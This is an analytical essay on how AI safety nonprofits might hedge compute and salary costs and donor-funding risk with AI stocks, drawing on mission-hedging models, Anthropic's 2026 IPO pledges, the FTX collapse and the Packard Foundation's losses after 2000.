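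Owning chips protects against rising rental prices, but it saves money only if the organization keeps the chips busy. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $240,000 to buy and $40,000 a year for power, space and repairs, and lasts four years. Each GPU-hour used costs about $1.43 if the server runs constantly, but $3.57 if it runs 40 percent of the time, which is more than the $2.95 that renting cost in late November. The owner breaks even if the server runs about 48 percent of the time.

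Investors and chip owners disagree about how long a chip stays useful. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against Nvidia in 2025, argues that large technology companies write off their chips too slowly and will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replies that his customers' contracts last longer than the period over which CoreWeave writes off its chips. H100 rents support Intrator so far, since the 2022 chip rented for more in late 2026 than a year earlier. But an organization that studies the largest models may need newer chips long before its old ones wear out, and it would then be trying to sell the old ones just as others upgrade.

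Cloud companies and AI developers sometimes donate credits, which an organization can spend on their services. Credits for a fixed number of GPU-hours are as good a hedge as a reservation, but credits in dollars don't protect against rising rents. A $100,000 credit would have bought about 51,000 H100-hours at the rent of November 2025, but only about 32,000 a year later. Providers can probably spare the most credits when they have idle chips, which is also when an organization could rent those chips cheaply.

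## A 2022 model of hedging AI progress

Neither safety groups' pay nor chip rents have reliably moved with AI share prices. The shares might still follow AI progress, which would matter to anyone who expects to need more money when AI advances quickly. Michael Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, modeled whether donors should hold AI stock for that reason, a strategy called mission hedging. He estimated how closely the shares follow AI progress and what the money could earn elsewhere, both of which an organization hedging its costs also needs to know.

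### From tobacco shares to AI shares

Roth Tran's case for mission hedging depends on whether a foundation's spending does more good per dollar as the problem grows. Suppose an anti-smoking campaign persuades 1 percent of smokers to quit for every $1 million it spends. That $1 million helps 100,000 people if there are 10 million smokers and 200,000 if there are 20 million. A campaign that persuaded a fixed number of people per $1 million would give the foundation no such reason to hedge, unless each additional smoker did more harm than the last.

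In her model, moving money between investments affects the foundation by changing its expected return, its exposure to the whole stock market, and how well the company's own ups and downs match the foundation's needs. Tobacco shares could match those needs and still be a poor choice because of their low return. In an interview for AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019), a summary of her work, she called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

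Hauke Hillebrandt later extended the idea to other causes, including AI safety, but this still left open how many shares a donor should own.

### Where to put the next dollar

Dickens imagines a donor who has half his wealth in a "legacy asset", such as shares in the company that made him rich, and half in a diversified portfolio. The donor sells a little of the legacy asset and can put the money into either the diversified portfolio or AI shares. Dickens thinks this choice matters more than the ideal final portfolio, because donors may take ten years or more to reach it.

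He compares the investments at the same volatility, 30 percent a year, which means borrowing to buy more of each. He considers two diversified portfolios. One holds the world's shares and bonds. The other, a "factor portfolio", favours investments with traits that have predicted high returns, such as a low price or a recent price rise.

| | Expected return | Volatility | Return after borrowing to reach 30% volatility |
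|---|---|---|---|
| Global portfolio | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |

The main version of Dickens's model also assumes that the good an extra dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress, so 10 percent more progress makes the dollar 10 percent more useful. He compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. If transformative AI is far away, somebody else will probably draw the same idea later, so each draw matters less.

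In his other version, a donor's wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and each dollar has a diminishing chance of making AI safe. Here, AI shares were the worse investment under every reasonable set of inputs. They would have needed a volatility of about 300 percent to be the better one.

Dickens thinks the second version may be more accurate, but admits he has no strong justification for either. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because an extra dollar might do less good if rapid progress left too little time for research to succeed. In that case, the donor should own fewer AI shares than usual.

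### What AI shares followed before 2022

An organization only needs to hedge against surprises in AI progress, so the model uses the volatility of progress rather than its average speed. Dickens estimated this volatility in three ways.

| Measure | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|
| Revenue of American industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6% to 19.9% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities | 4.3% to 8.9% |

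The revenue data are plentiful but have little to do with AI. The forecasts are about AI progress, but they come from a single question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Dickens had to convert dates into growth rates by taking the inverse of the years remaining. The benchmark scores improved by an average of 11 percent a year over the whole period and 41 percent a year in the last five years, but their volatility barely changed.

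He then compared three measures of AI progress with the yearly returns of a semiconductor share index and of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Measure of AI progress | Correlation with semiconductor shares | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Progress implied by the computing used to train models | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Progress implied by the size of models | 0.52 | 0.50 |

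Semiconductor shares did clearly better than the whole market on only one measure, so Dickens saw no reason to prefer them. These correlations are based on only ten to fourteen years of data, so even the highest could be due to chance. When he used only data from 2012 to 2021, the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress turned negative.

Dickens used other industries to get a larger sample. The average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, but it fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the return of the whole market. An industry's revenue can therefore grow strongly without its shares beating the market. He took 0.2 as the likely correlation for a simple basket of AI shares and 0.5 as about the highest anyone could achieve.

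### When the hedge wins

A formula from Jonathan Harris and a co-author (2022), in *When to diversify?*, makes the results easier to understand. They express the benefit of mission hedging as a yearly return, which an investor can add to the ordinary one:

mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of the good a dollar does

If the correlation is 0.2, and volatility is 30 percent for AI shares and 20 percent for AI progress, the formula gives 1.2 percentage points a year. The table applies it to the points at which AI shares overtake the global portfolio in Dickens's model.

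| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares win | Mission-correlated return at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.5 points |
| 15% | 0.3 | 1.35 points |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 points |
| Well below 10% | None that is plausible | |

AI shares need a mission-correlated return of nearly 1.5 points in each case, for a reason that a rough calculation from his inputs can explain. After borrowing, they return 4 points less than the global portfolio. They make up about 2.7 points because the donor already has half of his wealth in the global portfolio, so AI shares add less to his overall risk. The mission-correlated return has to supply the remaining 1.3. (This assumes a relative risk aversion of 2. Dickens gives 1.5 in one place and 2 in another, but his results fit 2.)

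The factor portfolio returns 11 percentage points more than AI shares, and it was still the better choice when Dickens made optimistic assumptions about the hedge. It can return more even in the futures that worry the donor. If AI progress in some year is one standard deviation faster than expected, AI shares would return 14 percent on average at a correlation of 0.2. The factor portfolio tends to do slightly worse when AI advances quickly, but it would still return 16 percent.

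Dickens thought there was a 70 percent chance that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar. He also thought there was a 20 percent chance that he had missed something critical.

Harris and his co-author seem more favourable to AI shares. In an example based on Dickens's research, where AI shares have a 0.3 correlation with the good a dollar does, they found it plausible that a donor with fairly low risk aversion would hold 20 percent of his portfolio in them. But that figure describes a final portfolio, for which Dickens's own estimates ranged from 5 to 24 percent in AI shares, alongside a diversified portfolio worth three to five times the donor's wealth. When Dickens limited the total to twice the donor's wealth, the best holding of AI shares fell to zero.

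The model leaves out any help a shareholder gives to AI companies. Harris's organization estimates that a dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and by less for the largest companies. If so, buying $1 million of AI shares would add at most about $30,000 to the companies' size.

### If the organization can't borrow

Few nonprofits could safely use the strategy that outperforms the hedge. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio with 30 percent volatility would have lost about 70 percent in the 2008 financial crisis. A loss that large would cut the hypothetical organization's $20 million endowment to $6 million, enough for seven months of work. Its lenders might also demand cash while prices were falling, as lenders to British pension funds did.

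Dickens thinks that investors who can't borrow at all should probably buy the hedge. Without borrowing, AI shares return 7 percent and the global portfolio only 5 percent. But the global portfolio returns less mainly because it contains bonds. On Dickens's figures, a broad share index would also return about 7 percent, with volatility of roughly 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for AI shares.

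Suppose an organization holds such an index and considers moving some of the money into AI shares. At a relative risk aversion of 2, the added risk is as bad as losing about 0.75 points of return a year. If AI progress has a volatility of 15 percent, and its correlation is 0.3 with AI shares and 0.2 with the index, the move adds about 0.68 points of mission-correlated return, which nearly offsets the added risk. If AI shares are no more correlated with AI progress than the index is, the gain is only 0.3 points and the organization should keep the index.

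### What has changed since 2021

Dickens's market data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. When he wrote, a large American broker was lending at less than 2 percent, but interest rates rose sharply later in 2022. At a borrowing cost of 4 percent, with his other inputs unchanged, the global portfolio would return 7.3 percent at 30 percent volatility and AI shares would return 7.6 percent. That would remove most of the case against the hedge. The true change is probably smaller, because bonds in the global portfolio would also pay more.

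AI shares may be more volatile than he assumed, which would have the opposite effect. At a volatility of 40 percent, the donor would reach his limit with only three-quarters of his money in them, and his expected return would fall below 6 percent.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) also provides better evidence on what the share prices track. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. The paper combines weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure, then estimates how each American company's share price moved with it, after controlling for the overall market's movements.

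The average link to AI use for high-technology companies was close to zero. Retailers had the most positive link of any industry. Among large companies, the chipmaker AMD had one of the fifteen most negative links, while Western Digital, which makes data storage, was near the positive end. A technology fund might therefore have tracked AI use little better than an ordinary index fund. AI use isn't the same as AI progress, but the result is consistent with what Dickens found for the S&P 500.

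AI progress can also make AI shares fall. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, studied two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek reported training R1 very cheaply, and Nvidia's shares lost 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025 as investors reconsidered how many chips the industry would need. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia lost 4.6 percent and the rival Chinese developer Zhipu AI lost 35 percent. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices on those days. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives similar but imprecise evidence from 2023 and 2024 that large technology shares did worse around releases of models that anyone can download than around releases of closed ones.

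If a breakthrough reduces the computing AI needs and chip shares fall, someone hedging a compute bill may not mind, because the bill may fall too. But a mission hedger would lose money just as AI becomes more capable and easier to copy.

Some donors think money will be needed most when AI shares are down. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum post about donors in the effective altruism movement, argues that AI shares would probably crash in the futures where AI goes badly. It acknowledges the reply that a crash would more likely mean AI had disappointed. *Most donors get risk wrong* gives a different reason: a crash would hurt many donors at once, so those who still had money could do the most good with it. If money is most useful after a crash, the mission-correlated return on AI shares is negative. Harris and his co-author expected the negative returns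 from owning the same things as other donors to be the largest of all.

### The baker's hedge

Dickens explains the weakness of mission hedging by comparing it with a bakery's hedge against wheat prices. If a bakery sells $100 of bread made from $90 of wheat, a 5 percent rise in the price of wheat cuts its profit by nearly half, from $10 to $5.50. Wheat futures would protect the bakery from this loss almost perfectly. By contrast, if AI progress is 5 percent faster than expected, a donor's extra dollar becomes only about 5 percent more useful, and no investment follows AI progress closely.

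Cost hedging, like the baker's hedge, concerns a bill, but the imaginary organization has no thin profit margin to magnify an increase and no futures market for researchers' salaries. If salaries rise 5 percent more than planned, it has to find $350,000, or 3.5 percent of its budget. It can leave a post empty or take the money from its endowment.

More generally, the mission hedge in Dickens's main version, as a share of wealth, is (1/γ) × correlation × (volatility of AI progress ÷ volatility of the shares). Merton's cost hedge has the same form, but replaces 1/γ with 1 − 1/γ and the volatility of AI progress with the volatility of costs. The table uses assumed values of 0.3 for both correlations, 20 percent for the volatilities of AI progress and costs, and 40 percent for the volatility of the shares.

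| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Mission hedge | Cost hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% of wealth | 0% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |

Cost hedging is the stronger reason only for an organization that cares a lot about keeping its work steady (γ above 2). The table's assumptions also favor cost hedging. It assumes that salaries have a volatility of 20 percent, and at 10 percent the cost hedge would be half as large. It also assumes a correlation of 0.3, which the pay records from 2022 to 2024 don't support.

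A safety group comes closest to the baker's position when it has promised a fixed piece of work. Suppose it accepts $1 million to test a set of AI models and expects to spend $900,000 of that on rented chips. A 5 percent rise in rents would cut its $100,000 margin by $45,000. It can't shrink the job, so it has good reason to hedge. Like the baker, it should fix the price of its main input, by reserving the chips or buying GPU futures if they are available. AI stock would be a less direct hedge, as shares in a tractor maker would be for the price of wheat.

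### If the market undervalues AI

Dickens suggests that the best argument for AI shares may be the belief that they will beat the market. He calculated how far they would have to beat it to be the better choice for the next dollar invested.

| Alternative investment | Assumptions about the hedge | AI shares must beat the stock market by |
|---|---|---|
| Global portfolio | Unfavourable: correlation 0.2, progress volatility 10% | 1 point a year |
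| Factor portfolio | The same | 10 points a year |
| Factor portfolio | Favourable | 3 points a year |

One point a year is a low bar for somebody who expects AI to transform the economy, but the gains also have to arrive early enough to spend. Dickens thought it 70 percent likely that AI would go from useful to transformative so abruptly that the gains would come too late. He gave a 60 percent probability that safety donors should not put extra money into AI stocks for any reason, including high returns.

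Investors who ignored him did very well. According to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC rose from about $64 in October 2022 to over $300 in December 2025, and shares in Broadcom rose from about $47 in November 2022 to $325 by October 2025. These gains support the view that AI shares were cheap in 2022, but they don't show that the shares are cheap now or that they work as a hedge.

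Borri and colleagues found that from March 2024 to March 2026, the fifth of companies whose shares rose most with AI use beat the bottom fifth by 0.6 percentage points a week, or about 31 points a year. Some of this gap may be a lasting reward for taking a risk that other investors dislike, and some may come from investors repeatedly revising their views of which companies would gain from AI. The donor can't count on further revisions in the same direction. The winning companies weren't simply technology companies, so the result doesn't show that a typical AI fund would have earned the same.

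Other investors may be hedging too. In Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a theoretical paper that AI agents wrote almost entirely, investors buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their income to AI. Their demand raises share prices, so buyers earn a lower return from the same future profits. If this lowered the expected return by 1 percentage point a year, a donor who borrowed to reach 30 percent volatility would lose 1.2 points a year. That loss would cancel the whole mission-correlated return at a correlation of 0.2, even if AI progress were as volatile as Dickens's highest estimate.

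## A safety group funded by Anthropic shareholders

A safety organization's finances depend on its donors' assets as well as its own, and some of its donors may soon be giving away stock in a single company, Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give away shares worth far more than the AI safety field spends in a year.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

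Investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, a fall of 21 percent in three sessions.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several promises to give shares to charity. The table lists their value at the $83 offer price. The two employee figures come from estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

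| Promise | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or prevent a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders will give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds, and can't sell some of the shares until as late as November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has given no timetable |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | $46 billion | It depends on what employees give |
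| Employees' own pledged shares | $20 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

In its stock market filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The employee programme is more concrete. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for every share a long-time employee pledges and one for every share a newer employee pledges.

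The Public Benefit Fund started with 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, which is reportedly the offer price. If the share price rose by half to $124.50 and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than double its starting value.

The value of pledges like these rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By November, the same pledge was worth three times as much.

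According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Sale restrictions on roughly 1.3 billion more shares end in four steps between 15 December and 2 February, and restrictions on another 1.7 billion end soon after Anthropic reports its annual results.

### What safety groups live on now

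At the offer price, the four promises add up to about $248 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $2.5 billion a year, more than its five largest funders expect to give in 2026. The figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI companies |
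|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its main donors made their money at Facebook and invested early in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Varies, because it advises many donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic in 2021, under an earlier name |
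| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, will probably give less than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient expected to give $2 billion to all causes that year, about half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. AI safety shares the other half with Coefficient's remaining causes.

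The share of this money tied to AI wealth depends partly on how AI wealth is defined. The last three funders in the table account for 22 percent of the 2026 total. Adding Coefficient brings the figure to 80 percent, but most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Facebook's parent, Meta, develops AI models but still earns most of its revenue from advertising. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied more than $200 million, about a fifth, of the money Coefficient directed in 2025.

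Different funders can get their money from the same source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters for the group's 2025 commitments, including Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund backed by an association of AI companies. A severe fall in AI shares could affect all three.

Money that a funder has already awarded is much safer than money a group hopes to receive. Redwood Research received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. A later fall in share prices wouldn't shrink that grant, but it could make the next one smaller.

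### How closely a grant follows a share price

Expected grants from Anthropic shareholders are what Merton called a shadow investment, and under his procedure a group should subtract them from the AI stock it would otherwise hold. To do that, it has to estimate how its grants respond to the share price:

shadow investment = value of expected grants × percentage change in grants when the share price changes by 1 percent

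The imaginary organization with the $10 million budget might expect a total of $4 million from one Anthropic employee who has $10 million of shares. The result depends on how she decides what to give.

| What the donor does | Grants after a 20% fall in the shares | Shadow investment |
|---|---|---|
| Has already sold $4 million of shares and set the cash aside for charity | $4 million | $0 |
| Gives a fixed number of shares | $3.2 million | $4 million |
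| Keeps $6 million for her family and gives away the rest | $2 million | $10 million |

In the last case, the organization absorbs all the gains and losses on her $10 million, although it expects to receive less than half of the money.

At a correlation of 0.3, the best hedge for the organization's $7 million payroll was $525,000 of AI equity. A donor who gives a fixed number of shares already exposes the organization to more than seven times that amount. The organization therefore has no reason to buy AI shares to hedge its payroll, and would be safer if the donor sold some of hers.

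It matters which company's shares the donor owns, because AI stocks don't always move together. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, partly because new investors put money in, while Nvidia's shares were lower in late November than a year before. On 23 November, the Nasdaq rose about 6 percent after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, but Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent. If a group depends on Anthropic donors and wants to own AI stock, buying other companies' shares would add less risk than buying Anthropic's.

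### When the money goes to somebody else

This assumes that the grants arrive, and there are good reasons to doubt that most of the promised money will reach safety groups. A group that sells its own AI shares because it expects grants could end up with neither the shares nor the grants.

Much of Anthropic's giving may go to causes other than AI safety. Its first gifts around the time of the listing came from a separate $50 million commitment to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might help workers who lose out to AI, or make direct payments to particular groups of people.

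The money may also come late. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement. A group with a five-year endowment might spend all of it before the accounts pay out.

Some groups will probably receive very little. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, expects Anthropic's staff to favour technical research and testing that companies can use. It thinks MIRI and PauseAI, which campaign to stop or slow AI development, are unlikely to benefit much. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk.

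The windfall may still force those groups to pay more for staff. Redwood advertised its higher salaries a year after its large grant from Coefficient, and MIRI's biggest raises followed a year of unusually high donations. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that safety groups' pay follows their grants more closely than it follows share prices. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* asks whether charities can find enough capable people to absorb the money. If they can't, they will bid against one another for staff.

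Two groups with $7 million payrolls might both have to raise pay by 10 percent, or $700,000, because AI shares have gained 40 percent and new money has reached the field. If one receives an extra $3 million from Anthropic's staff, it can easily afford the raises. If the other receives nothing, it could still have covered the first year of higher pay with the gain on $1.75 million of AI equity, had it owned that much.

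An organization therefore benefits more from holding shares itself than from a donor holding them if the donor is likely to fund its competitors instead, or if its bills will come due before the donor can sell. If a donor were certain to send money wherever costs had risen, that donor could hold the shares for everyone, and the organization would gain nothing by owning them too.

The second group has a real cost to hedge, but it may be badly placed to hedge it with AI stock. METR tests AI companies' models, and MIRI wants those companies to stop what they are doing. If either organization owned shares in the companies, critics could fairly question its motives.

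### Todd's warning

In 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a crash in AI stocks could harm safety groups through their donors. From the price of options on Nvidia's shares, he calculated about a 15 percent chance that the shares would lose more than half their value within a year. (A reader using another measure from the options market got about 5 percent.)

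Todd thought AI stocks could crash even while the technology kept improving. Spending on chips had grown so fast that AI software would need to earn hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years to justify it, and investors might sell if AI revenue failed to double in a year. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, and donors could lose half their capital. Todd still kept about half of his own stock market exposure in AI companies. He advised safety groups to plan for a crash, and noted that one might at least come when dangerous AI looked further off.

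Nvidia's shares roughly doubled between September 2024 and October 2026, then lost nearly half their value within weeks. The fall was almost as large as the one Todd had described, but it came more than a year after his warning and took the shares back to about their September 2024 price, so donors who had owned them since then were no poorer. Investors were still backing AI, and bought a record amount of Anthropic stock in the middle of the slump.

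It is too early to tell whether the slump will reduce grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025, but most of Nvidia's fall came afterwards.

Funders may also spend more because they expect AI wealth, so a slump could reduce grants before any Anthropic money arrives. When Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, it said it expected much more funding for such work in the future. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* takes this to mean AI wealth, and adds that both organizations had lowered the standard a grant must meet. If the wealth shrinks, they may have to raise the standard again.

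### The Future Fund's lost grants

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed how quickly the failure of one asset can affect grantees. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes and had committed about $160 million in grants by that September. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

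Some groups also risked losing money they had already received, because FTX's creditors might have a claim to it. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's lawyers investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of several effective altruism charities, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

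Groups that had lost a grant turned to the remaining funders. But Meta's shares fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, so Moskovitz and Tuna also had less to give. Bankman-Fried's and Moskovitz's fortunes shrank in the same year, though a group funded by both would have seemed to have independent sources of income, one from cryptocurrency and the other from social media.

Donors who hold Anthropic shares pose a milder version of this risk. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had legitimately earned. A group could lose future grants in a crash, but it shouldn't have to repay past ones. It can protect itself further by waiting for the money to arrive before signing a lease or hiring a team.

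### Whether to keep donated shares

A donor may give the group Anthropic shares instead of cash. The donor cannot take the shares back, and the group has to decide whether to sell them.

American charities generally pay no tax when they sell donated shares, so keeping $2 million of Anthropic stock is much like buying it with a $2 million cash gift. Few treasurers would put a large cash gift into one newly listed company. The table compares three policies, assuming the price moves steadily over the following year. The schedule sells a quarter of the shares on receipt and another quarter every three months.

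| Policy | Shares lose half their value | Shares gain half their value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | $2 million | $2 million |
| Sell in four parts | $1.63 million | $2.38 million |
| Keep for a year | $1 million | $3 million |

Selling on a schedule spares the board the regret of selling everything on the worst day, but it leaves much of the money at risk for months. It makes most sense for a holding so large that selling it all at once would move the price. A $2 million holding is too small to do that, because it is about 23,000 shares and investors traded 857 million on the first day. Anthropic matches employees' gifts with non-voting Class N shares, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that these generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

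The group has reason to sell its Anthropic shares because it will probably depend on the same donors for its next grant. If the shares fell, the group would lose part of its reserves just as those donors had less to give. MarketWatch's columnist gives a weaker reason to sell soon, which is that the price may drift down as more insiders become free to sell. The release dates are in the prospectus, so investors can already allow for them.

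If Anthropic turns out to be worth far more than $1.5 trillion, the group will benefit even if it sells its shares, as long as the donors, who still own most of theirs, keep their promises to give. Believing that Anthropic is worth that much is therefore a weaker reason for this group to keep some shares than it would be for a group that expects no further gifts.

A group that tests Anthropic's models could lose work if it keeps the shares. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer. The group may also learn about a model's flaws before investors do, and trading on that knowledge could be illegal. It could decline the shares or, if its rules allow it to accept them, commit in advance to selling each gift the day it arrives.

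Other groups can choose their hedge separately from the gift. The imaginary organization could sell the whole $2 million gift and, if it expected no more money from Anthropic's shareholders, put $525,000 of the proceeds into a fund that holds stock in many AI companies. This would give its payroll the same protection the organization would have chosen without the gift, and leave nearly $1.5 million in cash for salaries.

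## Two foundations that kept one company's shares

Two of the largest foundations in the United States kept the shares their founders gave them, although a charity can sell such shares the day it receives them. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation lost most of its money when technology shares crashed after 2000, while Lilly Endowment later became the country's largest private foundation.

### Packard's two stocks

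David Packard, a co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, died in 1996 and left his foundation $6.2 billion of the company's shares, which he had encouraged the trustees to keep. In 1999 Hewlett-Packard spun off its measurement business as a new company, Agilent, which left the foundation with what the Packard Foundation's *Our Investments* calls a "two-stock portfolio".

Its assets peaked at $17 billion in June 2000, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003). By January 2003, Hewlett-Packard's shares had fallen 74 percent, and the foundation still had 87 percent of its assets in the two companies. The table combines figures from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Report* (2001), *Foundation Assets Sag* and *Cutting Its Losses* (2003).

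| Year | Assets at end of year | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $13.1 billion | $409 million |
| 2000 | $9.8 billion | $615 million |
| 2001 | $6.2 billion | $455 million |
| 2002 | $4.8 billion | $229 million |
| 2003 | | $200 million (budget) |

The Packard Foundation's assets fell by 63 percent in three years, and grants account for less than a fifth of the drop. The foundation had planned its spending during the boom. In early 1998 it intended to more than double its giving in two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Packard Way*. Its grant awards rose by 50 percent in 2000, although its assets shrank by a quarter that year.

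When the cuts came, Packard laid off 60 of its 160 staff, ended a science programme at 30 tribal colleges and cut arts grants from $15 million to $3.5 million. Unlike the FTX Future Fund, it honoured the multiyear grants it had promised, so many charities lost their funding only when a grant came up for renewal. One research centre that relied on Packard for 8 percent of its budget had started economizing a year ahead, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*.

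In early 2003 the shares Packard bequeathed to the foundation were worth about $1 billion less than when he left them, a much smaller loss than the fall from their peak. The foundation suffered so badly because the boom had led it to hire staff and start programmes. A safety group could make the same mistake by expanding after a good year for AI shares.

The Hewlett Foundation, whose money came from the same company, had diversified far earlier, according to Fortune's *Money Well Spent* (2007). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports* (2004) shows that Hewlett lost about 6 percent on its investments in 2002 and paid out 40 percent more in grants than the year before. Packard lost very roughly 16 percent that year, after allowing for the grants it expected to pay.

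Packard's trustees decided in the summer of 2002 to halve their holdings in the two companies by the end of 2007. In 2003 they authorized a move into index funds and bonds, and in 2007 they hired the foundation's first chief investment officer. Because they waited, the foundation took almost the whole loss before it began to diversify. "We had a great run," George Vera, the foundation's finance chief, told the Chronicle.

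### What happened to technology pay

Packard spent its money on things like preschools and conservation, so it had little reason to expect its costs to fall along with its shares. A nonprofit that employed engineers in Silicon Valley would have had more reason to expect this, much as an AI safety group does today.

Mann and Luo (2010), in *Crash and reboot*, used official payroll records to track average pay in Silicon Valley's high-tech industries. The figures are in 2000 dollars.

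| Industry | Average pay, 2000 | Average pay, 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-tech | $120,064 | $101,057 | −15.8% |
| Computer manufacturing | $222,965 | $125,799 | −43.6% |
| Software publishing | $158,090 | $126,415 | −20.0% |
| Scientific research services | $84,945 | $87,467 | +3.0% |
| Internet, telecoms and data processing | $104,638 | $116,620 | +11.5% |

Overall, pay fell with share prices. However, these records count stock options as wages, so part of the drop in pay simply reflects the drop in share prices. Computer manufacturing, where pay fell most, accounted for about a tenth of the jobs. Without it, average pay fell by about 9 percent. A quarter of all high-tech jobs also disappeared, which could change average pay even if nobody who stayed took a cut.

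The speed of the fall also suggests that it came from stock options. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) reported that average pay in these industries rose by nearly 36 percent between 2001 and 2008, before adjusting for inflation. Combined with Mann and Luo's figures, this implies that pay dropped by about a fifth between 2000 and 2001. Employers seldom cut salaries that fast, but gains from options can disappear within months. A nonprofit that paid only salaries would have saved much less when pay fell.

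Suppose a nonprofit had a $7 million payroll in 2000, planned for pay to rise with inflation, and held $1.5 million of Hewlett-Packard shares as a hedge. A 74 percent fall in the share price would have cost it $1.1 million. If its salaries had followed the high-tech average, its annual payroll by 2004 would have been about $1.1 million below plan, and the shares would have been a reasonable hedge. If they had followed salaries in scientific research services, its annual payroll would have been $210,000 above plan, on top of the loss on the shares.

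Research services are probably the closer match for a safety group, though they include biotechnology firms, which attracted a lot of investment in those years. The dot-com crash is therefore some evidence that technology workers become cheaper when technology shares fall, but much weaker evidence that a research nonprofit's payroll falls too. AI labs also pay partly in stock, so the same caution would apply to any fall in their pay.

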